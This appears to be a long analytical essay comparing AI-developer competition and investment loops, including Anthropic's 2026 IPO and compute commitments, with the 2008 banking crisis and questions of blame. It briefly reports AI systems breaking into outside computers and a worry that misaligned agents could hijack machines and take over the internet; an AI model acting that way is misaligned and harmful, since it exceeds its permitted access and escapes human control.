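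Anthropic had accepted a longer delay earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This fits the model in which a leader uses its lead to be careful. A long delay by a company without a lead would be better evidence against the race models.

OpenAI's pauses count against Tan's prediction that a warning shot would not slow the race. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, but Amodei (2026) cited it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of his two main reasons for calling for a slowdown. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it. Research on near misses distinguishes between seeing a disaster that almost happened and seeing one that was avoided, and Amodei saw the attack in the first way. Employees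 have also expressed doubts about the pace of development, and several other companies found that their own systems had broken into outside computers. It is too early to say whether this caution will last once memory of the incidents fades.

### Is the race overstated?

If competitors can catch up within a few months, coming first may not be worth much. In the earlier example from Tan's model, where the second state gets nothing, a state has a reason to go first once the prize exceeds 12.5. If the second state would get 40 percent of the prize, the prize must exceed 62.5. If the two states would share it equally, neither ever gains by going first.

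Short leads can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer that is only slightly ahead takes few precautions because a rival could easily overtake it. The danger depends on whether winning brings a lasting advantage. A company that expects rivals to copy its model within a few months has little reason to take great risks to finish first. But if a slightly better AI can speed up the development of the next one, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody can catch up.

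Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. Tech Trenches reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to the study. This does not show that Anthropic's lead will last, since competitors can also use AI in their research.

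Safety may also help a company sell its products or hire good staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". He asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

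Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a theoretical reason to think competition can improve safety. In his model, one company supplies a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads these sellers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the supplier may spend too little, because others receive part of the benefit. Frontier developers are often in the supplier's position, although they also sell directly to the public.

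Customers mainly pay for protection against harm to themselves. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data, but has less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital. Developers therefore have a much stronger commercial incentive to protect their customers than to protect third parties.

Amodei says the race to the top, in which a company leads by example, works best for the company in front, but that being in front also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy both its safety practices and its speed. If those practices are inadequate, as thezvi believes, copying them does not make up for the added speed. Neither side has measured which effect is larger.

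### How AI differs from banking

By the test from Goodhart's example, competition between AI developers produces a different kind of failure from a fire sale. One pension fund could have sold all its gilts without doing much harm, but a single developer could cause a catastrophe by releasing a sufficiently dangerous AI, even if it had no competitors. Competition matters because it can make such a release more likely, not because many harmless releases add up to a harmful one, so the prisoner's dilemma describes it better than the bank run does.

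There are thousands of banks but only a handful of frontier AI developers. A small group can watch its members more easily and is more likely to reach an agreement, as Hume said of neighbours who want to drain a meadow. But each member's conduct also matters more. Toronto-Dominion avoided the worst of the 2008 crisis by leaving a risky market, although its customers and country still felt some effects of other banks' mistakes. An AI developer that stops has even less protection against a reckless rival if the danger is global.

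Bank regulators have agreed ways to measure capital and leverage, though they have sometimes set the limits badly. AI has no comparable measure of danger. UA.News reports that OpenAI has proposed a common measure of model capability, but that its chief scientist acknowledges that companies calculate it differently. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, citing bank supervisors as a precedent. METR's work at Anthropic is an early example, but according to Tech Trenches, the published report lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it.

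Banking also has a long record of failure. Schularick and Taylor could study 79 major crises, and their forecasts were still often wrong. AI has had no catastrophe on that scale, so nobody can judge whether a given level of precautions is enough from how often it has failed. The incidents of 2026 help researchers find specific faults, but researchers can infer little about the risk of a disaster from a short record without one, as with the Shuttle's first 24 flights.

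Banking crises do lasting damage, but governments know how to stop many of them. The Bank of England ended the gilt crisis by buying bonds for 13 days, and people can start new banks after old ones fail. Some AI failures would be recoverable too, since a developer can withdraw a faulty model or repair a weakness that its agents have exploited. Others might not be, because a company can't withdraw a system that it no longer controls or a copy that has been stolen. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

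## Investors and spending commitments in AI

In the race models, developers hurry to beat their rivals. They may also hurry because they have promised to pay for more computing power than they can yet afford. The argument is that investors who expect AI to be very profitable give developers capital, which developers use to sign compute commitments, or contracts to pay for chips or data-centre capacity over future years. To make the payments, developers need much more revenue, which comes mainly from new models. Each successful release then raises investors' expectations, which leads them to provide more capital for further commitments.

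Mills (2026) describes part of this loop in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. She writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations and face pressure to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. Nobody in the loop has to be reckless, since each step can be sensible given the one before. Readers can check these steps at one developer in the share prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026.

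### The first link: expectations and capital

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, and its seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic receives about $79.4 billion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. SpaceX had set the previous record for an initial public offering in June, when it raised $75 billion, or about $86 billion after it sold extra shares.

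Investors supplied a great deal of capital, but their expectations had fallen during the autumn. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered their valuation to about $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to about $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Anthropic's shares then closed their first day at $97.17, 17 percent above the sale price.

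These valuations depend on future growth. According to the Swedish news report *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* in Dagens PS, Anthropic's owners based their hope of a valuation above $2 trillion on a forecast of $190–200 billion in revenue in 2028. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so revenue would have to nearly triple to meet the forecast.

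### The second link: capital and compute commitments

News reports give very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing, partly because the company kept signing contracts and partly because the totals include different things.

| Total | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | End of 2025 | Hosting and computing contracts that Anthropic could not cancel |
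| $417 billion | Early 2026 | All long-term commitments |
| $518 billion | September draft of the prospectus | Deals with six partners, some of which Anthropic can cancel |
| $782–807 billion | October, outside estimates | Every deal named in the public prospectus, including maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | November, amended prospectus | Anthropic's own total for computing and infrastructure up to 2045 |

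The first two totals come from Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025 and adds $125–150 billion of reserved capacity to reach the total in its title.

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists the deals behind the September figure. Deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chip maker Broadcom account for $413.7 billion (80 percent of the total), nearly all of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computing. The rest comes from a deal with Elon Musk's xAI, which Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice, and a supply agreement with the chip maker AMD.

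By late October the SpaceX deal (SpaceX owns xAI) had grown from $84.5 billion to as much as $120.5 billion, and Anthropic had disclosed new suppliers. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, reported the New York Times' tally of up to $807 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reached $782–807 billion by adding up a similar list. That range includes at least $145 billion for which Anthropic had made no fixed dollar commitment. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the amended prospectus lists $150–175 billion of such spending separately from $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. On a like-for-like basis, the company's own total seems to be at least $250 billion higher than the October estimates.

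When the payments fall due and whether Anthropic can avoid them matter more than the size of the total. According to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), about $70 billion is due within 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. Revenue would have to grow by half to cover those five deals, not counting staff pay.

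### Ordering too little or too much

Developers have to order most of their computing before they know how much customers will want. Anthropic told investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) quotes the company's warning that without enough computing it might be unable to train competitive models or serve customers.

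Executives at richer companies have worried less about investing too much. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Google has advertising income to fall back on if he is wrong. Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from AI, and in February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company could go bankrupt if it bought computing capacity for tenfold annual growth and grew only fivefold.

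Suppose a developer can spend 60 on enough computing to serve sales of 100, or 120 on enough to serve sales of 200. The small order earns 40 whether demand is 100 or 200. The large order earns 80 if demand is 200 and loses 20 if it is 100. The developer should place the large order only if it thinks the chance of high demand is above 60 percent. But if customers it can't serve would move to a rival, costing it another 40 in future business, the threshold falls to 43 percent. Competition can therefore make a large order sensible even when the developer thinks high demand is less likely than low demand.

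The result is worse when two developers compete for the same growth. Suppose demand will certainly rise by 100, but all the new customers will choose the same company if they can. If both developers have room for them, each is equally likely to win them. If one developer wins them, the other loses the same 40 in future business.

| | Rival places a small order | Rival places a large order |
|---|---|---|
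| Developer places a small order | 40 | 0 |
| Developer places a large order | 80 | 10 on average |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better with a large order whatever its rival does, so both place one and earn 10 on average instead of 40. The loser then pays for computing it cannot use to serve customers, although neither developer misjudged total demand.

### The third link: revenue from new models

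Anthropic disclosed that models released in the six months before 30 September 2026 brought in more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). This is the most striking evidence for the loop, but it does not measure how much revenue would disappear if the company released nothing, which is what the loop depends on. If customers who spend 100 a month on one model all switch to its replacement and still spend 100, the new model brings in all the revenue without adding any.

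A developer that stopped releasing models would probably start to lose customers fairly soon. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind the models that companies keep to themselves. After a year without a release, a developer's customers might be able to get something similar elsewhere for much less.

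Anthropic's growth gives this some support. Its revenue rose 145 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 45 percent from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, attributes the slowdown partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer. Even so, 45 percent is very fast growth for one quarter, especially if customers were disappointed.

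The need for new models also makes the business less profitable than it first appears. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. That figure excludes the cost of model development, which used most of the company's computing. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of research and development as a cost of serving customers would reduce it to about 55 cents. The choice of half is arbitrary, but some such adjustment makes sense if a model earns most of its money within a few months.

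In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its safety measures could slow it down against less cautious rivals. It also says it believes the market will reward safe and reliable AI, although Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* notes that the company describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear. The warning and the belief could both be true if customers reward the safety measures they can see and rivals gain from skipping the ones they can't.

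### The fourth link: releases and expectations

A good release can help a developer raise money. The Paypers, citing a Reuters source, reports that while OpenAI was seeking commitments from investors ahead of Anthropic's listing, it told them its growth had accelerated after it launched Astra. But investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic in October, weeks after it released Claude Opus 5.5. Investors seem to want evidence that a new model brings in money, so a release that disappoints customers can lower expectations and make capital more expensive, while the developer's payments for computing stay the same.

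### Do Minsky's categories fit?

Minsky classified borrowers by whether their income covers the payments they owe, and by that test Anthropic looked safe in 2026. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and $3.4 billion of that remained after it paid for equipment. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Investors held notes they could exchange for shares, and the notes gained value as the company did, which its accountants recorded as a loss.

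UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September. The share sales in November should bring that to about $250 billion. That would pay for more than three years of computing at the rate due in the next 12 months, even if customers paid nothing. Mowshowitz similarly notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion.

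The answer is less clear for later years. Mint reports that about half of the $900.9 billion, or about $450 billion, is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic could pay a little over half of that from the $250 billion and would need the rest from customers, lenders or shareholders. It is in the position of a hedge borrower today, but it could become a speculative one if its revenue stopped growing.

The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic gets computing it can use in return for its committed payments, while a borrower who repays a bank gets nothing new. But a fixed payment magnifies gains and losses in much the same way as debt. A company with revenue of 150 and fixed costs of 120 makes 30, but if its revenue falls by a third, it loses 20.

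One arrangement with Broadcom is closer to what Minsky described. Anthropic may borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to help pay for the chips it leases. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but the rate rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, annual interest would rise from about $3.8 billion to about $5.5 billion when the company was earning less than planned. In that case the lender could also exchange debt for shares at 85 percent of their market price, receiving about $118 of shares for every $100 of debt.

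CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* adds that some kinds of default could make much of the lease debt due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the loan. Anthropic did not expect to issue any of the notes before its listing, so this risk is hypothetical for now.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Several of the companies that sell computing to Anthropic also own part of it, sell its models or compete with it.

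| Company | Minimum or expected payments by Anthropic | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion by 2033 | Shareholder, reseller and competitor |
| Amazon | $110 billion by 2036 | Shareholder, reseller and competitor |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion by 2033 | Shareholder, reseller and competitor |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Possible lender, and guarantor of some leases |

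Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) report in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which bill the customers and keep a fee. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add $15 billion more.

Critics call it circular when a chip maker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports the money as sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. The sales are real, since the developer gets working chips, and manufacturers often help customers buy their products. These deals are risky because the chip maker's sales, its investment and perhaps its loans all depend on the developer eventually finding paying customers.

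The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 circular deals made since 2023, according to Radio Generation's *IMF warns AI investment correction, debt and cyberattacks could destabilise markets* (2026). The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, linked to $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Even if the AI companies spent all the money they had received on keeping those promises, they would still need $450 billion from customers or new investors. Yeni Şafak reports that the IMF fears a "triple whammy" if AI disappoints, in which share prices fall, borrowers struggle to repay and the promised revenue never arrives.

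Guarantees can tie the companies together more tightly. In a $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will cover the difference. For example, if $60 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $30 billion, Broadcom would owe $13.5 billion. The other investors would bear the remaining $16.5 billion.

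The guarantee makes the deal safer for each lender, but Broadcom would probably have to pay at a bad time for its own business. If Anthropic could not pay because demand for AI had collapsed, used AI chips would be hard to sell and Broadcom's other customers would be buying less too. According to the UA.News article on the $895.4 billion, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School told Fortune that such guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system.

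### Warnings of an AI bubble

In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, was fairly calm about the AI boom. He said companies were paying for it mainly with their own capital, so a fall in share prices need not spread through the financial system. In its stability report of 13 October 2026, the IMF was more worried, mostly because borrowing had grown.

The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that the largest cloud and data-centre companies issued less than 1 percent of the world's new investment-grade bonds in 2024 and now issue 10 percent. Investors are also borrowing more. Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report, says that hedge funds' share positions and loans to buy shares have grown from 10 to about 15 percent of advanced economies' output since 2024.

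The IMF also gave the example of a hedge fund called Situational Awareness, which lost money in July 2026 on large AI investments bought with borrowed money. Its lenders demanded more collateral, which forced it to sell. If many funds held the same shares, their sales could become a fire sale like the one in the gilt market. The Bank of England raised similar concerns that month about borrowing in the stock market and about the bonds that AI companies are issuing, Realtid reports.

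Neither institution predicted a crash. *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* (Bentzien, 2026) reports the IMF's view that the core AI companies have been profitable so far, which makes their high share prices less worrying. But the IMF also saw growing evidence that AI might need less investment than expected or produce smaller economic gains. Cheaper AI would benefit customers but could ruin a company that had committed to paying for ten years of expensive capacity.

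### A market crash and an AI disaster

A fall in AI share prices, which could cost investors trillions of dollars, is a different kind of failure from an AI system doing great damage. Either could happen without the other, but each could make the other more or less likely.

An AI disaster could cause a market crash. Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring public backlash and new regulation on the whole industry, even if its own models were not involved. One developer's carelessness can therefore cause losses for its rivals' shareholders. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also quotes the company's warning that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

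A crash could help or harm safety. Developers that could not raise money would sign fewer contracts for new computing capacity, and progress would probably slow, giving safety researchers more time. But developers short of cash would also have reason to release models sooner and cut work that did not bring in revenue. Safety research could suffer as maintenance did at the companies Repenning and Sterman studied.

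Progress might not slow immediately, because the developer would already be committed to paying for several years of computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at most 27 percent of its computing to serve customers. If customers bought less, it could train new models on the spare capacity at little extra cost, for as long as it could pay its suppliers.

### How much power shareholders have

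Anthropic's founders designed the company to limit shareholders' influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out three main protections:

- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit;
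- the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors (four of seven, according to OnlyCFO);
- the founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

Prince had to explain himself to Citigroup's shareholders, who could have pressed its board to replace him. Anthropic's new shareholders can't outvote the founders or choose most of the board. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe.

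These protections are strong against an impatient shareholder but weaker against other pressures. Google and Amazon can demand their minimum payments no matter who controls the board. Shareholders can also sell, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money or attract staff with shares. The founders are also large shareholders. Together they own about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, although they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares.

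The directors' legal duty to balance profit against other interests allows them to give up money for safety but does not specify how much. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he sees it as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* raises the question of what would happen if the trustees tried to use their majority on the board because they had decided that the founders were no longer committed to safety.

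OpenAI expects to go public in 2027 at the earliest, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called listing in 2026 "ill-advised". Staying private avoids the pressure of a daily share price, but OpenAI still has investors to satisfy. The Paypers reports that the company was seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and told investors to expect revenue to keep growing quickly.

Shareholders who own stakes in many companies may want AI developers to slow down. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of every large company, including an AI developer. If the developer rushes, its expected value rises by 10, but the risk of an accident lowers the combined expected value of the other companies by 30. The fund gains 0.5 from the developer and loses 1.5 on the rest. An investor who owns shares only in the developer gains. The legal scholar Madison Condon made this argument about oil companies and climate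 change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020).

It is harder to apply to AI, because a diversified fund also owns shares in Google, Nvidia and other companies that profit from the boom. The fund has no financial reason to consider harm to people that does not affect share prices. The founders' 50.1 percent would also let them block a fund that wanted more caution as easily as one that wanted more profit.

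### Reactions to delays

Dagens PS reports that AI shares fell sharply after Amodei urged the industry on 12 September to slow down. His proposal would have affected every developer and their suppliers, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors treat one company that delays alone.

Anthropic's listing is more relevant to that question because its prospectus disclosed a training delay, which *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) attributes to security concerns. Investors knew about the delay and still paid more than the target price for the shares, though they might have paid even more without it. OpenAI also continued to seek money from investors after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

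Customers' reactions are harder to see. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, even though the company held back its Mythos model for most of that time. Customers evidently did not leave in large numbers, but they could still buy other Claude models.

Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's appeal for restraint, explaining that he wanted to slow models that could fully automate AI research, not the kind it was selling. It can therefore delay its most advanced work for a few weeks or months without giving up much current revenue. A year without releasing a better model would cost far more, and no leading developer has tried that.

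## Whether anyone is at fault

Bankers and AI developers have both defended risky decisions by saying that competition left them little choice. According to Rebuilding Macroeconomics, a British research network, systemic risks "rarely arise as a result of directly attributable individual wrongdoing". Whether that is true of 2008 depends on what counts as wrongdoing. There are at least four standards:

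- crime, such as lying to the buyer of a security;
- breach of professional duty, such as a valuer's duty to report honestly what a house is worth;
- carelessness about risk to other people, even if no law or professional code forbids it;
- failure to support a rule that would restrain everyone.

A banker who makes risky loans may be careless even if the loans are lawful. A banker who lends carefully but lobbies against tighter rules may share the blame for what other banks do.

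### What the official inquiry found

In January 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress had set up, concluded that the crisis was avoidable and resulted from "human action and inaction". Financial firms had traded mortgage securities that they had never examined or knew to be defective. The commission's main example of inaction was the Federal Reserve's failure to set prudent standards for mortgage lending, which only the Fed had the power to do. The commission also rejected the excuse that regulators lacked authority. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission could have made the big investment banks hold more capital.

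The majority wrote that a crisis of this size "cannot be the work of a few bad actors", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*. But the majority assigned special responsibility to public leaders, regulators and the chief executives of the firms that failed.

A crisis can be avoidable even if no single bank could have avoided it. Several of the commission's main examples are decisions that only a public authority could make for everyone. These examples support the view that restraint by one bank would not have been enough, but they also mean that some officials failed to do their jobs.

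Six of the ten commissioners, all Democrats, endorsed the report, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*. Three of the four Republicans, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, dissented together in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. They argued that the majority had paid too little attention to other countries. Britain, Spain and Australia also had housing bubbles, with very different mortgage systems, and lobbying in Washington could not explain why banks failed in Germany and Iceland. They put more weight on cheap foreign savings, which lowered borrowing costs in both America and Europe.

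According to the Los Angeles Times, they thought the crisis was unavoidable. However, in their statement they also criticised lenders, rating agencies, and managers who held too little capital and relied on overnight loans. They wrote that nobody yet knew whether the credit bubble had been rational.

The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, mainly blamed the government's housing policies. In *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011), he complained that the majority had described the crisis without explaining what caused it.

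### False information about mortgages

A bank that bundles mortgages into a security tells investors about the loans, including how much of each house's value the borrower paid with their own money. Suppose a house is worth $200,000 and the mortgage is $160,000. The buyer seems to have put in $40,000, so the price could fall 20 percent before the buyer owed more than the house was worth. But if the buyer borrowed that $40,000 from a second lender on the same day, they have none of their own money in the house, and any fall in price would leave them owing more than it is worth.

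Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found false information of this kind in 7 to 14 percent of loans. Borrowers defaulted on these loans 70 percent more often than on similar loans. All the reputable firms had sold securities containing these loans without giving investors a discount.

The best-known review of this research, *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020; final version 2021), found a much larger problem. It reports that 48.8 percent of loans in securities without a government guarantee had at least one of three faults: a hidden second loan, a false claim that the borrower would live in the house, or an inflated valuation.

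The highest figure, 48.8 percent, depends heavily on how researchers judge valuations. Hidden second loans affected about 10 percent of loans and false claims about occupancy about 7 percent, so at least 32 of the 48.8 percentage points must come from valuations alone. Researchers identified inflated valuations by comparing them with a computer model's estimates. Griffin says the model was more accurate than the valuers, whose errors were too often on the high side. But a high valuation can still be an honest mistake.

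The evidence of what banks knew is more damaging. Banks paid outside firms to check the loans, then put many that failed the check into securities anyway. Eleven banks acknowledged detailed accounts of such practices in settlements with the US Department of Justice. Banks have paid at least $137 billion in public settlements over these securities.

Griffin has a financial interest in the subject. He owns one company that advises government agencies in fraud cases, and another that has sued banks over mortgage fraud for a share of any money recovered. But the banks' admissions are evidence whether or not one trusts his judgement.

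### How much of the crisis fraud can explain

False loan data can explain only a small part of the losses directly. In the Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), Willen, Foote and Gerardi replied to an early draft of Piskorski and colleagues' paper. They supposed that 15 percent of loans were misreported, that these defaulted 1.6 times as often as the rest, and that investors believed everything they were told. The true default rate would then be

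(0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 1.6) = 1.09

times the forecast. If investors expected 8 percent of loans to default, about 8.7 percent would. For subprime loans made in 2006, the real default rate was about 40 percentage points higher than expected.

The same calculation with the larger figures in Griffin's review gives a bigger effect, but still not a very big one.

| Share of loans misreported | Extra risk of default on those loans | Default rate when investors expect 8% | Share of the 40-point gap explained |
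|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 8.7% | 2% |
| 48.8% | 70% | 10.7% | 7% |
| 48.8% | 97% | 11.8% | 9% |

Willen and his colleagues also doubt that investors were so trusting. Buyers who know that some sellers lie can allow for it, as people do when they buy used cars. Piskorski and colleagues found that the worse securities did not sell at a discount, which suggests that buyers could not tell which ones were worse. But buyers could still have paid a little less for all of them.

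Fraud could also have done harm by pushing up house prices. Lenders who overstated incomes and valuations could lend to people who could not otherwise have bought a home, and those buyers' purchases raised prices for everyone. Griffin compares postcode areas where the worst lenders had a large market share with areas where they had a small one.

| Share of lending by the worst lenders | House prices, 2003–2006 | House prices, 2007–2010 |
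|---|---|---|
| Large | +60.9% | −32.5% |
| Small | +25.9% | −5.4% |

This could explain much more of the crisis, because the fall in house prices made so many borrowers default. But the same lenders also made many reckless loans without lying about them, and Griffin doubts that anyone can separate the two effects. He accepts that the comparison does not prove causation. American fraud also cannot easily explain housing booms in countries that made little use of such securities.

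Inflated credit ratings gave these securities a much larger market, because many pension funds and insurers could not check the loans themselves and relied on ratings. Griffin reports that rating agencies raised CDO ratings above what their own models produced, and that without these adjustments the AAA portions, supposedly the safest, would have received only a BBB rating. The inflated ratings were probably due to a mix of dishonesty and wishful thinking.

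On this evidence, false loan data directly explain less than a tenth of the unexpected subprime defaults. Fraud and inflated ratings together may well have made the boom larger, but no study shows by how much. A serious crisis seems quite possible even without fraud, since lenders and investors would still have borrowed heavily on the assumption that house prices would not fall.

### Why so few bankers went to prison

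More than 1,700 bankers went to prison after the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, according to Griffin. After 2008, only one US investment banker went to prison for his part in the mortgage crisis, according to UT News' *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020). The inquiry into the crisis had referred possible crimes to prosecutors, but by then the legal deadline for many claims had passed, according to The Fiscal Times (2011).

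The small number of convictions is weak evidence that there was little crime. *The Financial Crisis on Trial*, a study of the cases against individuals, attributes the small number to a lack of money and a poor choice of cases. It also found that prosecutors struggled to prove criminal intent by any one senior person because so many people shared in each decision. When competition spreads the harm from a decision, a court may therefore be unable to punish anyone for it, because the knowledge it would need as proof is divided among many people in a large organisation.

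### Duty, care and support for rules

Breaches of professional duty are easier to establish. The rating agency S&P had a written code that barred its fees from influencing its ratings. In its settlement with the government, S&P acknowledged that it had delayed a stricter model for CDOs partly because the model might lose it business. When one agency's model gave a lower rating than its rival's, the agency often adjusted the result to match. Analysts who do this may be responding sensibly to competition, but they are selling their opinion as independent when it isn't. The managers who overruled their engineers before the Challenger launch failed in a similar duty.

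There is also good evidence of carelessness. The inquiry's majority wrote that lenders often showed "a willful disregard for a borrower's ability to pay", according to PBS's *Financial Crisis Commission Strikes Some Common Ground*. In 2005, Countrywide and Washington Mutual required little or no documentation for 68 percent of their option ARMs, loans that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. The charge of carelessness is weaker against an investor who read the available data and made an honest mistake about house prices.

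Hardly any large financial firm has a good record of supporting a common rule. The commission found that the industry had spent heavily on lobbying and helped weaken its own regulation, and that firms could choose their regulators in "a race to the weakest supervisor". Chuck Prince of Citigroup is a partial exception because he asked regulators to restrain every bank, but he did so privately and when the boom was nearly over. A firm that says it cannot be careful alone has an especially strong reason to support a rule for everyone, so opposing such a rule undermines its excuse.

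### A small part in a large harm

Most people who contributed to the crisis made only a tiny difference to it. Suppose a financial crisis would cost the public $10 trillion, and a bank's decision raises the chance of one by one in a million. The expected external cost is

$10 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = $10 million

This is the average cost to other people if the bank made the same decision many times. If the bank earns $2 million from the decision and nobody else benefits, society loses $8 million on average. The bank has little reason to notice this loss, because if a crisis would cost it $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $50,000.

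Ten thousand such decisions raise the chance of a crisis by about one percentage point. If a crisis costs $10 trillion, the expected cost of those decisions is about $100 billion. The $10 trillion assumption is not extreme, since Griffin cites an estimate of more than $22 trillion for the 2008 crisis.

American courts sometimes judge carelessness in a similar way, using a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. By this test, the bank should give up its $2 million.

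The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people are wrong to ignore very small effects and very small chances. In one of his examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, but together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

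The hardest part in practice is knowing the probability. No bank can measure a one-in-a-million change in it, and some decisions that look alike may differ a thousandfold in their effects. A family that bought a house in 2005 also helped push prices up, but only slightly, and had no good way to see the danger. A large bank had more influence and could have found out more, so it is reasonable to expect more of it.

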